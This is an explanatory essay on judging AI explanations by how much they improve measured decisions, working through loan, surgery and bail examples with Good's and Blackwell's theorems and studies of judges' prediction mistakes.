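# When to give an explanation that lowers measured decision quality

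## What does it mean for an explanation to lower decision quality against a benchmark?

Banks, hospitals and universities use machine learning models to help people decide whether to lend, whether to operate or what to study. An explanation is information about why a model gave its output, such as a list of the features that counted most against a loan applicant, or a heat map of the parts of a chest X-ray that drove a risk score. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds these explanations, have mostly judged them by indirect signs, such as how faithful they are to the model's workings or how easily people understand them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions in a specified task. On their account, faithfulness and clarity matter only as far as they contribute to that improvement.

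An explanation can then have negative value, because people who receive it may make decisions that score lower. Whether those decisions are also worse depends on what the scoring leaves out.

### Three cases and a reply

Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* (2025) set out an early version of the proposal. A reader responded in the comments, partly "for mischief's sake", with three cases where someone should perhaps get an explanation even though it will make their decisions worse as measured by the benchmark.

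An AI counsellor advises a college student against majoring in physics. The advice is accurate because the major would make her more likely to regret her choice after graduation. Then she learns the reason, which is that the physics department mistreats women. The commenter can imagine some students signing up anyway, out of indignation and to uphold values that a personal regret rate does not measure.

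The loan officer's case is similar. A model rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that the applicant has less job security because they are trans. The officer learns this and grants the loan. If the bank scores officers by profit from repaid loans, and the model estimated the risk correctly, the officer has accepted an expected loss.

In the last case, a model advises against an operation, and the surgeon decides to operate after learning that the advice was based on the surgeon's own inexperience with the procedure. The commenter doesn't say why the surgeon operates. The surgeon may have training that the model has no record of, may think that surgeons have to get experience somewhere, or may just be overconfident. An outsider who sees only the decision and the explanation can't tell which.

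The broader complaint behind the cases was that justifications for explainable AI sounded to this reader like ways of getting irrational humans to follow the algorithm. The reader wanted something closer to the principle of respect for persons in the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. In the reader's view, a black-box algorithm imposes a value system on the people subject to it, and an explanation might make up for some of that harm.

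Hullman partly agreed. She replied that a fuller understanding of explanations should account for their value when the decision problem may be misspecified, meaning that its formal description does not match the decision someone actually faces. She added that the paper's last paragraph discussed this. But she wrote that while it would be nice if the fuzzier work in explainable AI were fuzzy because researchers were exploring such situations, as far as she could tell they struggled to state clear goals even for tasks that suit optimisation.

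Her reply shows how the three cases fit into the theory. Whoever built the counsellor used the regret rate as the utility function, but that was not the utility function of the student who enrols in physics. Her case is therefore not a counterexample to the idea that good decisions maximise expected utility. To see where else such a description can go wrong, we need to know its parts.

### The decision problem and its benchmark

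A decision problem consists of the available actions, the uncertain states of the world, their probabilities, the information available, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) assembles a definition of this kind from statistical decision theory and information economics, and calls the information that reaches the decision maker a signal. A signal is useful because it correlates with the state, as a forecast does with tomorrow's weather or a credit history does with repayment.

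Guo and colleagues illustrate the definition with a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The state, s, is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The action, a, is 1 for a biopsy and 0 for none. The doctor's signal has three components: the features of the case, X, such as a chest X-ray; a model's prediction of the patient's risk; and an explanation of that prediction, Z. The utility function u(a, s) gives these scores:

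| | Disease (s = 1) | No disease (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (a = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy (a = 0) | ε | ε |

The number ε lies between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of disease given everything the doctor has seen, a biopsy has an expected score of p and no biopsy has an expected score of ε, so the doctor should order the biopsy when p is at least ε. ε alone has to account for both the doctor's reluctance to put healthy people through a procedure and the doctor's fear of missing an illness. The table leaves out anything else the doctor or the patient cares about. This u is the measured objective, the utility function used to score the decisions.

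The benchmark is the best expected score on the measured objective that any decision maker could reach with the information available. It belongs to an imaginary agent who knows all the probabilities in the problem, revises them correctly on seeing the signal, and then picks the best action every time. For a signal V,

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ].

The inner expectation averages over the states that remain possible once the agent has seen the signal, and the outer one averages over the signals the agent might see. Without a signal, the agent must choose the same action for everybody, and the best score is R(∅) = max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]. The value of information of V is R(V) − R(∅).

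Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in five has the disease and that ε is 0.3. An agent who knows only this will biopsy nobody, since 0.2 is less than 0.3, and will score 0.3. Now suppose that a quarter of patients have suspicious X-rays, and that 65% of these patients are ill, compared with 5% of the others. The ideal agent biopsies only the patients with suspicious X-rays and scores 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.3875. The X-ray's value of information is the difference between the two scores, 0.0875.

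Loss against the benchmark is an expected loss, fixed when the decision is made, so it does not depend on the outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast. A dry day does not make that choice a mistake, and an experimenter should ask whether it maximised expected utility given the forecast. Similarly, whether an applicant repays or defaults does not show whether the loan officer's decision to lend was good by the bank's measure.

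### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues build three measures from these pieces. The lay summary of *Explanations are a Means to an End* presents them as three questions: how much there is in the task for an explanation to bring out, how much of it people are missing when they decide unaided, and how far their decisions improve once they have the explanation.

The theoretic value of explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the gain to an ideal agent from seeing the features of each case. In the invented example it is 0.0875. The explanation Z does not appear in the formula because an ideal agent who already has X learns nothing more from an explanation computed from X and the model's prediction. People use the information in X less efficiently, and an explanation may help them use more of it, for instance by letting them compare the features the model relied on with their own sense of what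 matters. R(X) is the upper limit on what that kind of help can achieve. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, concludes that this limit is a property of the task, so researchers cannot raise it by switching explanation methods. A task where R(X) is barely above R(∅) is a poor one for testing explanations.

The human-complementary value measures how much the features add to the information in people's unaided decisions. The researcher collects the decisions people make without the explanation, H, gives them to the ideal agent as a signal, and calculates how much the agent would gain from seeing the features as well: R(X) − R(H). R(H) is the ideal agent's score when it sees only H, which can be higher than the people's own score. If doctors order biopsies too freely, their orders still carry information about who is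 ill, and the ideal agent can use that information while correcting for the excess. Guo and colleagues put the human-complementary value at about 0.12 in a medical example that uses hospital X-rays, with blood tests for heart disease as the state and a rule applied to radiologists' reports as a stand-in for the doctors' choices. The explanations on their own contributed little of this value.

People may also have private information, meaning facts about the case that aren't available to the model, and R(X) is then too low a ceiling. Guo and colleagues check for this by giving the ideal agent both the features and the human decisions. If the agent scores higher with both than with the features alone, the decisions must contain information that the features lack, and the higher score becomes the ceiling.

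The behavioural value of explanation is the only one of the three that requires giving people the explanation and seeing what they do. It is the change in their average score:

B(with explanation) − B(without explanation).

Everyone sees the features and the model's prediction, a random half also see the explanation, and B is the average of u over the decisions each group actually makes. In the invented example, suppose doctors without the explanation order biopsies for only the suspicious quarter of patients. Their average score is 0.3875, the best possible. Doctors who see the explanation order those biopsies too, but also order them for a third of the patients with clear X-rays, who make up another quarter of all patients. For each of these extra patients, the expected score is 0.05 with a biopsy and 0.3 without one. The average therefore falls to 0.325, and the behavioural value of the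 explanation is −0.0625.

The other two measures can't be negative, provided that the ceiling includes any private information people have. Each subtracts the best score attainable with less information from the best score attainable with more, and an ideal agent can ignore extra information that doesn't help. B can be negative, because people in the experiment may follow an explanation when they would score higher by ignoring it. In an earlier experiment on judging the sentiment of beer reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, one type of explanation lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It is hard to see what more important goal could have justified that loss of accuracy for the participants.

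The measured effect of an explanation also depends on what it is compared with. Another reader, commenting on Hullman's 2025 post, described a radiologist who is answerable for mistakes and so may rationally decline to use an unexplained tool, even one more accurate than the average expert. The reader suggested that an explanation that gives this radiologist a way to review the tool's reasoning could increase uptake, even if the resulting decisions score below those of a standard AI system. For this radiologist, the alternative to a prediction with an explanation is no prediction. An experiment that gives both groups the prediction does not make that comparison, so a negative result does not show that the explanation would do harm in the radiologist's hospital.

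If the measured objective is the right one, Hullman and colleagues give two possible causes of a negative behavioural value. People may fail to extract the relevant information from what they see, or they may extract it but fail to work out the best response. This distinction is a strength of the framework because it helps diagnose why an explanation lowered decision quality. But a loan officer who fully understood the explanation, knew the odds of default and lent anyway would also be recorded as having made one of these two errors.

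### When the utility function itself is in doubt

The June 2025 version of the paper was a position paper. In a passage headed "Alternative Views", its three authors conceded that some decisions do not fit any given utility function or any body of past data. Hullman presumably had this passage in mind in her reply. The concession is substantial because the benchmark needs both a utility function to average and records of similar cases from which to estimate the probabilities.

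The 2026 revision no longer has this passage as a closing section. Its discussion of related work is followed by a short impact statement and the references. The revision does offer a method for a narrower problem, where an evaluator is unsure which utility function is correct. For example, doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues recommend that the evaluator analyse a whole class of decision problems instead of just one.

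In the biopsy problem, which has two states, the utility function affects the doctor's choice only through the threshold ε, the probability of disease at which the doctor switches from one action to the other. Other two-action problems about the same disease can have different thresholds, and the evaluator can build the payoff from any decision about the disease out of these threshold problems. So the evaluator recomputes R for every threshold between 0 and 1. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as useful for every decision that depends on the same state, whatever the utility function. Statisticians call this ranking the Blackwell order. The recommended figure for the theoretic value of explanation is the worst case, the smallest value of R(X) − R(∅) across the thresholds.

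In the invented example, a doctor with a threshold below 5% would biopsy everybody, and one with a threshold above 65% would biopsy nobody, so the X-ray changes neither doctor's decision and has no value to either. The worst-case value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is always zero, because someone who would act at any probability has no use for evidence. It becomes informative only when the evaluator narrows the range to thresholds that a sensible doctor might hold, and choosing that range is again a judgement about values.

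A more serious limit for the three cases is that every utility function in the class scores actions against the same states. In the bank's problem, the state is whether the applicant will repay, and the evaluator can vary the threshold to represent officers who are more or less afraid of default. But the officer in the comment cares about why the applicant is a bad risk. No threshold on the probability of repayment can express that concern, because any threshold treats two applicants with identical odds the same, even if one has insecure work because of discrimination and the other because of a seasonal trade. To represent this officer, the evaluator would have to add the reason for the risk to the states and score lending differently depending on it. Hullman calls the method a way to "generalize slightly" and says that subjectivity remains, since there are many ways to set up a decision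 problem and somebody has to choose one.

An evaluator who uses a different scoring rule from the decision maker can misread what the decision maker believes. Hullman and colleagues developed this argument for laboratory studies, where the belief that an action reveals depends on the scoring rule. A doctor who orders a biopsy under a threshold of 0.3 shows a belief that the risk is at least 30%, but under a threshold of 0.03 the same order shows only a belief that the risk is at least 3%. If the doctor uses 0.03 and the evaluator applies 0.3, the evaluator will misread a sound decision about a patient at 5% risk as a gross overestimate. In the invented example, the extra biopsies lower the average score by 0.0625 under the evaluator's rule but raise it by 0.005 under a threshold of 0.03.

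Researchers often leave room for this kind of misreading. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions and found 39 that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's choices. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants a well-defined decision problem in at least one condition. In the other 29, participants had to fill in part of the problem themselves, and in some studies they had to guess what would count as doing well. Researchers can avoid this by telling participants the scoring rule and judging them only by that rule. This works well for a laboratory task with a cash bonus but less well at a bank, where a loan officer can know exactly how the bank scores decisions and still care more about something else.

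Let w represent the decision maker's full values, which include everything that person cares about in the decision, measured or not. An experiment that finds a negative behavioural value shows that people's decisions scored lower on the measured objective, u, when they had the explanation. It does not record how those decisions scored on w, on average, with or without the explanation. The average on w may also have fallen, in which case the explanation made the decisions worse. But it may have risen, in which case the explanation made them better and the decision makers would accept the loss in u.

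## How can one explanation lower the measured score and serve the decision maker's values?

A loan officer who lends at an expected loss on the bank's measure, u, may still gain on w, the officer's full values. In an invented example, with amounts in units of $100, a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 40. A model has rejected a group of applicants, a quarter of whom would default. Lending to one of them therefore scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 on u, and refusing scores 0.

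The model rejected half of the group for job insecurity caused by discrimination and the other half for job insecurity caused by seasonal work. Both halves default at the same rate, so the cause doesn't matter to the bank. The officer shares the bank's interest in profit but also puts a value of v on each loan to someone in the first half. Such a loan averages −2.5 + v on w, while a loan to a seasonal worker averages −2.5 on both w and u.

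### Two thresholds

Without the explanation, the officer can't tell the halves apart and has to treat everyone alike. Lending to the whole group scores −2.5 + v/2 per applicant on w, because only half of the loans bring v. So the officer lends to everyone if v is above 5 and to nobody if it is below 5.

With the explanation, the officer can decide about each half separately. Seasonal workers get no loan, however large v is. The others get one if −2.5 + v is positive, so the threshold falls to 2.5.

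| Value of v | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Change in u per rejected applicant | Change in w per rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Lends to nobody | Lends to nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 5 | Lends to nobody | Lends to the first half | −1.25 | v/2 − 1.25 |
| Above 5 | Lends to everyone | Lends to the first half | +1.25 | +1.25 |

At v = 4, the explanation leads the officer to lend to half the people they would otherwise have refused. Each of those loans scores −2.5 on u and 1.5 on w. Averaged over all rejected applicants, u falls by 1.25, or $125, and w rises by 0.75. At v = 6, an officer without the explanation lends to everyone, which scores −2.5 on u and 0.5 on w. The explanation lets this officer stop lending to seasonal workers, which raises u to −1.25 and w to 1.75.

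Each threshold is also the expected profit the officer gives up for each loan to a victim of discrimination. With the explanation, that is 2.5. Without it, it is 5, because the officer has to make two loans for one of them to reach such a person. An officer with v = 4 will make these loans only with the explanation. An officer with v = 6 will make them either way, but gives up 2.5 less per victim reached with the explanation.

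Neither officer learned anything about credit risk, since the two halves are equally risky. But an experimenter who records only u could misread the fall at v = 4 as a mistake about credit risk and the rise at v = 6 as a lesson learned about it. An experiment with equal numbers of the two types of officer would find no average change in u, although every officer had gained on w.

The same derivation works for other numbers. If lending loses c on average and a fraction q of the rejected applicants are victims of discrimination, the threshold for v is c with the explanation and c/q without it. The explanation lowers u by qc when v is between c and c/q, and raises u by (1 − q)c when v is above c/q. If only a tenth of the group were victims of discrimination, the explanation would lower the bank's score for every officer with v between 2.5 and 25, though only by 0.25 per rejected applicant.

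### Good's theorem

The last column of the table has no negative entries because free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who then maximises that same utility. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). According to Brian Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

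In the proof, P(e) is the probability of receiving message e, and W(a | e) is the expected utility of action a after receiving it.

1. Before any message arrives, the expected utility of an action is the average of what it would be after each message: W(a) = Σ P(e) W(a | e).
2. An agent who decides now has to pick one action for all messages. The best the agent can do is max over a of Σ P(e) W(a | e). Call the action that achieves this a*.
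3. An agent who waits can pick the best action for each message, and expects Σ P(e) max over a of W(a | e).
4. After every message, a* is still available. The best action after that message is therefore at least as good as a*, and averaging over the messages makes the total in step 3 at least as large as the one in step 2.

Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Waiting is strictly better if there is some chance of a message after which a* is no longer best. At v = 4, a* is to refuse everyone, which scores 0 after either message. Refusing is still best after "seasonal work", but lending scores 1.5 after "discrimination". The average of the two maxima is 0.75, which is the gain in the table.

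The proof depends on step 4, where after each message the agent picks the action that is best on the utility function that the theorem is about. The officer picks the actions that are best on w, so the officer's expected w can't fall. But those actions need not be best on u. For example, after the message "discrimination", the officer lends, although refusing is best on u. So the proof sets no lower limit on the change in u.

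The change in w is the change in u plus the change in the payoff that u omits. If w can't fall, the loss on u can't exceed the gain in the omitted payoff, so knowing that payoff sets a limit on the loss. At v = 4, the bank's score falls by 1.25 while the omitted payoff rises by 2, since half of the applicants now bring 4 each.

The proof does not depend on where v comes from. An officer who wanted to avoid lending to trans applicants would gain on w from an explanation that identified them. Information can help someone pursue a value whether or not that value deserves to count. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Gerhard Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between political demands of anti-discrimination and the principle, which Good defended, that people should use all their evidence.

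### What the theorem assumes

Good's conclusion is about what the agent expects before the message arrives, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. It also rests on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms and Schwarz spell out. An explanation can violate nearly all of these assumptions.

First, the officer must be able to get the information without giving up anything of value. If reading an explanation took the officer time worth 0.8 per applicant, it would not be worth reading at v = 4.

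Learning must also leave the actions and their consequences unchanged. Skyrms borrows an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Schwarz's example, adapted from Bradley and Steele, is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after finding out who the villain is. An explanation can also change the consequences of the bank officer's actions. Suppose that the officer has v = 2 and would feel guilty about knowingly refusing a victim of discrimination, and that this guilt would lower w by 1. Without the explanation, the officer refuses everyone, feels no guilt and scores 0 on w. With it, the officer has to choose in half of the cases between lending, which scores −0.5, and refusing, which now scores −1. The officer lends, so the explanation lowers w by 0.25 and u by 1.25, and the officer has a good reason not to ask for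 it. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating reading the spoiled novel and reading the fresh one as different acts. If we treat refusing the same way, the explanation removes the option of refusing in ignorance, so a* is no longer available in step 4 and the proof doesn't apply.

Good's theorem also assumes that the choice to learn doesn't affect what there is to be learned. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected you to look out of the window before choosing between them. Looking tells you which box to take, but you get more money if you don't look. A bank's applicants can also respond to whether the decision maker will be informed. If they find out that officers see the model's reasons, some may start to attribute their insecure work to discrimination, and the default rate among applicants with that message may rise.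 The theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares informed and uninformed decisions about the same applicants, and a policy of showing officers the reasons may attract different ones.

Good also relied on Savage's decision theory, in which the probability of each state doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an action partly for what it indicates about the state. An officer's choice to read an explanation usually indicates nothing about whether the applicant will repay, so the difference between the two theories matters little for ordinary loans.

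People are most likely to violate the assumption that the agent will interpret the message correctly and then choose the best action, and knows this in advance. The message need not be certain. Paul Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extended Good's argument to evidence that only makes a proposition more or less probable, as most explanations do. Suppose the message about the applicant's job insecurity is right in 80% of cases. An officer who knows this will lend when the message is "discrimination" if 0.8v − 2.5 is positive, so v must be above 3.125. At v = 4, this uncertainty reduces the gain on w from 0.75 to 0.35, which is still positive.

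An officer with v = 3 who believes that the message is always right lends whenever the message is "discrimination", and expects to gain 0.25 on w per rejected applicant. But each of these loans actually scores 0.8 × 3 − 2.5 = −0.1 on w, so per rejected applicant the officer loses 0.05 on w and the bank loses 1.25 on u. The theorem still holds under the officer's own probabilities, but those probabilities are wrong, so the explanation makes the decisions worse on both measures.

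### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared a message with no message. To compare one message with another, we need a result from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment, in this literature, is any signal whose probabilities depend on the state. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell removed the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

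*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result as the equivalence of three conditions on a pair of signals:

- Someone who has the first signal can produce the second from it by adding noise. The second signal is then a garbling of the first.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with the second signal is also possible with the first.
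- Every Bayesian decision maker, whatever their prior and whatever they want, likes the first signal at least as much as the second.

The message that is right 80% of the time is a garbling of the perfect one, made by swapping the perfect message for the other one with probability 0.2. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) represents each signal as a matrix E of message probabilities, with one column for each state. E′ is a garbling of E if E′ = GE for some matrix G with no negative entries and columns that each sum to 1. Here G has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. Whatever value officers put on these loans, they should like the perfect message at least as much as the noisy one. The bank loses 1.25 at v = 4 with either message, because the officer lends to half of the group in both cases.

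Throwing a message away is the most extreme garbling, so having the prediction and an explanation is at least as good as having the prediction alone, on any utility function. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) gives a slightly stronger version that keeps the actions and the prior fixed and varies only the utility function. This fits the bank and the officer, who differ only in their utility functions. The proof works with the combinations of actions and states that a decision maker can bring about. Without the explanation, the officer can lend to everyone, lend to nobody or decide by lottery. With it, the officer can also lend to only the first half or only the second half. The original options remain available, so the best option is at least as good as before on both u and w. But the best option on w need not be the best on u.

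Some pairs of signals can't be ranked, because neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose that instead of explaining its model, the bank bought a credit report. The report picks out a tenth of the rejected applicants, regardless of why they were rejected, and this group has a default rate of only 15%. Lending to one of them would score 2.5 on u, so the report would be worth 0.25 per rejected applicant to an ideal agent who maximised u, while the explanation would be worth nothing. To an officer with v = 4, the report would be worth 0.45 and the explanation 0.75. A bank that chose between the two by their value on u would choose the report, which is less useful to this officer.

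Jian Li and Zhou (2015) show in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* that Blackwell's ranking also holds for people who dislike unknown odds, as long as they can commit in advance to how they will act on each message.

### An explanation that adds no information

An obvious weakness of the example is that an ideal officer who had the applicant's file and the model's rejection would learn nothing from the explanation, because software computed it from those two inputs.

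Guo and colleagues state this formally in Proposition 1. If a fixed function computes the explanation Z from the features X and the prediction Ŷ, the benchmark with all three equals the benchmark with X and Ŷ alone. An agent can drop Z from the larger signal to get the smaller one, or compute Z from the smaller signal to get the larger one, so each signal is a garbling of the other. By Blackwell's theorem, each is therefore at least as good as the other, which makes them equally good. By the same reasoning, an ideal agent who has X gains nothing from Ŷ. The result also holds when the explanation method adds random noise of its own, because its output is still a garbling of X and Ŷ.

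The proof depends only on who could compute what, not on the utility function. The proposition therefore holds for w as well as for u, and appealing to unmodelled values does not avoid the result. An officer with v = 4 who has the applicant's file and knows the model can work out the model's reason, provided that the file contains the facts behind it. That officer already lends to the first half and gets the 0.75 without an explanation, so gains nothing from receiving one.

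The explanation in the example must therefore be valuable because the officer falls short of this ideal. Perhaps the officer doesn't see all the facts. If the officer's screen shows only the word "reject", the explanation passes on part of the file. It is then a garbling of the file, so an ideal officer would do at least as well by opening the file itself. Guo and colleagues studied a task where people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They found that explanations made up of highlighted words or similar reviews carried, on their own, roughly 40 to 50% of the value that an ideal agent could get from the full text.

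Other facts may not be in the file. A list of influential features might include "eight months in current job", but not that the applicant lost the previous job for being trans, unless someone had recorded it. The explanations in the loan case and the physics case both include a fact like this, about why a feature has its value. No function of the features can supply that fact, so someone who knows the background has to add it. Proposition 1 doesn't cover such an explanation, which can be new information even to an ideal agent who has the whole file and knows the model.

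An officer may also have the whole file but not know how the model uses it. Suppose the file records both insecure work that discrimination caused and a short credit history, and either could have led to the rejection. The officer thinks the two equally likely, and v now applies to lending to people whom the bank turned away because of the effects of discrimination. The numbers are the same as before, so at v = 4 the explanation is again worth 0.75 for this applicant. But this time the officer learns something about the model that also applies to the next similar file. Such explanations therefore become less valuable as the officer gets to know the model, and one good description of the model could replace many of them. The officer does need some knowledge to start from because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a person who knows nothing about how features and predictions relate to the state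 has no basis for judging a prediction or its explanation.

An explanation that contains nothing new might also help an agent whose reasoning is limited. Guo and colleagues describe two such agents. One in effect works with a garbled version of the features, as a tired officer might after skimming a long file, and an explanation helps if it is easier to use than the features. The other has the right beliefs but chooses somewhat at random, and an explanation can help it see when the prediction is likely to be correct. When people judged the hotel reviews, highlighting the words that counted most raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so some of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading.

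Good's theorem doesn't protect an officer whose reasoning is limited, because it assumes that the officer updates correctly and makes the best choice after every message. The limited reasoning that makes an explanation useful to this officer also means that the explanation can do harm, as measured by w as well as by u.

The evaluator's description of the problem can hide all of these gains. If the only states are "repays" and "defaults", the explanation is no more informative than a coin toss, because the two halves of the group default at the same rate. A reader who commented on Jessica Hullman's post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* argued more generally that a framework is defective if it maps two possibilities that call for different decisions to the same point.

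Once the evaluator adds the reason for the rejection to the states, the best expected score on w for an officer with v = 4 is 0 without the explanation and 0.75 with it. Proposition 1 still holds in the larger problem, so an officer who could already work out the reason would score 0.75 either way. To find what the explanation is worth on w, the evaluator must know both what the officer values and what the officer already knows about the applicant and the model.

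## Does an override express a value, private information or a mistake?

Evaluators can see people's decisions but seldom have a record of what those people value or know. The most revealing decisions seem to be overrides, where someone departs from the model's recommendation. But people override models for at least four reasons. They may care about something the measured objective leaves out, or have information about the case that the model lacks. The recommendation itself may have given them a motive to follow or defy it, and sometimes they simply make a mistake.

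### Four reasons to overrule a model

The surgeon in the reader's comment operates after learning that the model advised against it because of her inexperience. Suppose the model puts the patient's risk of dying at 12%, and the hospital's policy is to operate only when the risk is below 8%. If the surgeon knows that a senior colleague will assist and that this lowers the risk to 5%, she has private information. She has the same goal as the hospital, and a model that took the colleague into account would have given different advice.

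She knew about the colleague all along but needed the explanation to tell whether that mattered. If the model had advised against the operation because of the patient's weak heart, a more experienced assistant might have made little difference.

Now suppose the model recommends an operation for throat cancer because 80% of such patients survive for five years with it and 70% without it. The surgeon accepts both figures but declines to operate, with the patient's agreement, because the patient would lose the power of speech and the model counts only survival. Her override expresses an unmodelled value, so more facts about the patient's chances of survival wouldn't settle the disagreement. The hospital's records will show a loss of ten percentage points in expected survival.

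A surgeon might also operate against a model's advice to show the hospital that it still needs her judgement. Her preference then comes from the recommendation. If the model had given her only the same risk figure, she would have had nothing to prove and would not have operated. Or she may have no such motive and no colleague to help, but mistakenly think she is better than her record suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, separates two kinds of error in judges' predictions: responding to irrelevant signals and combining the relevant ones badly.

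The commenter also raises the possibility that surgeons have to get experience somewhere. This is another value the model leaves out, because it scores the operation by what happens to this patient, while the surgeon's practice benefits later patients.

| Source of the override | What would remove the disagreement | Likely effect on the measured score, u |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Giving the model the same facts | Rises, if the surgeon uses the facts well |
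| Unmodelled value | Adding the missing outcome to the score | Falls |
| Preference created by the recommendation | Giving the surgeon the risk estimate alone | Usually falls |
| Error | Correcting the surgeon's beliefs or reasoning | Falls on average |

The same questions apply to the student who enrols in physics after learning that the department mistreats women. If she has already arranged to work in a lab that treats women well, she has private information, and her chance of regret is lower than the counsellor's estimate. If she accepts the estimate and enrols out of indignation, she is acting on an unmodelled value. If she enrols because she dislikes being told what to do, the advice created the preference. And if she assumes without evidence that only others will be mistreated, she is making a mistake.

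Outcomes can help identify private information. If the senior colleague makes a difference, patients whom the surgeon operates on against advice should die less often than the model predicts. Outcomes help less with the other three sources. If 70% of the throat cancer patients survive without surgery, as predicted, their surgeon may have decided not to operate in order to preserve their speech, or because of a mistaken belief that surgery would not improve their chances.

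### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

Economists have encountered this problem in court records. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make this prediction and compared it with judges in New York City. In one simulation, letting the algorithm decide could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

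Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so these figures are estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on two facts: courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge therefore releases some people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran simulations under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen that wasn't in the records.

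Even a perfect estimate would not show what the judges were trying to do. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. One has a 30% chance of missing court and is raising two children alone. The other has a 20% chance and no dependants. The judge releases the parent. An algorithm that minimises missed court dates would release the other defendant, cutting the expected number of missed dates by a third while jailing the same number of people. The judge may have estimated both risks correctly and released the parent because of the children. A researcher who counts the algorithm's choice as better assumes instead that the judge cared only about missed dates and got the risks wrong.

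Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. An omitted payoff is an outcome that matters to the decision maker but is missing from the researcher's score for the decisions. They guarded against this bias partly by studying bail decisions. *Man and machine* points out that decisions about whether to jail convicts often involve more than the risk of reoffending, whereas the judges in this sample were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

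They also looked at other outcomes judges might care about. A judge might accept some missed court dates to prevent violence, or some extra risk to keep racial disparities down. If the judges had been giving up part of the measured score for these aims, the algorithm should have done worse on them. In the simulations, it instead reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities.

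That is good evidence against those aims, but it can't rule out aims that nobody recorded. A judge who is legally required to ignore a defendant's children may still care about them, and the court file might not mention them.

### Choices that no utility function can explain

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) studied judges in the New York courts by testing a broad class of utility functions together rather than checking particular aims one by one. He asked whether any function in the class, combined with any private information a judge might have had, could account for that judge's decisions.

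Rambachan's October 2022 draft defines the class of preferences a judge may have. A judge wants to avoid both releasing someone who then misses court and jailing someone who would have turned up. The judge may give these two errors any relative weight, and the weight may vary between kinds of defendant, but the researcher has to specify which characteristics can affect it. Race might be one, since some judges may be prejudiced, and age another, since some may be lenient towards the young. All other characteristics, such as past failures to appear, may change the judge's estimate of the risk but not how the judge weighs the two errors. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

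A judge with such preferences has a threshold for each group of defendants who share the specified characteristics. Anyone in the group whose risk is below the threshold goes home, and anyone above it goes to jail. The risk here is the judge's estimate from everything in the file and the courtroom, and the test assumes that these estimates are accurate. So no set of released defendants in the group can have an average failure rate above the threshold, and no set of jailed defendants can have one below it. Rambachan's Theorem 3.1 puts these two facts together:

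max over x₁ of μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min over x₁ of μ̄₀(x₀, x₁), for every x₀.

Here x₀ stands for the characteristics that the judge may care about directly, and x₁ for those that only indicate risk. The failure rate among released defendants is μ₁, and μ̄₀ is the highest rate that jailed defendants could have had under the researcher's assumptions. If the inequality holds for every group, some utility function in the class can explain the judge's decisions. If it fails for any group, no function in the class can explain them, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, and Rambachan says that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

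An invented example shows how the test works when nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done. Among defendants of the same race and age, a judge releases some who have missed court before, and 40% of those released miss it again. The judge also jails a fifth of the defendants with clean records. A more lenient colleague, who sees much the same mix of defendants, releases 95% of those with clean records, and 10% of that group miss court. The rate for all defendants with clean records is therefore at most 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, which assumes that everyone in the remaining 5% would have missed court.

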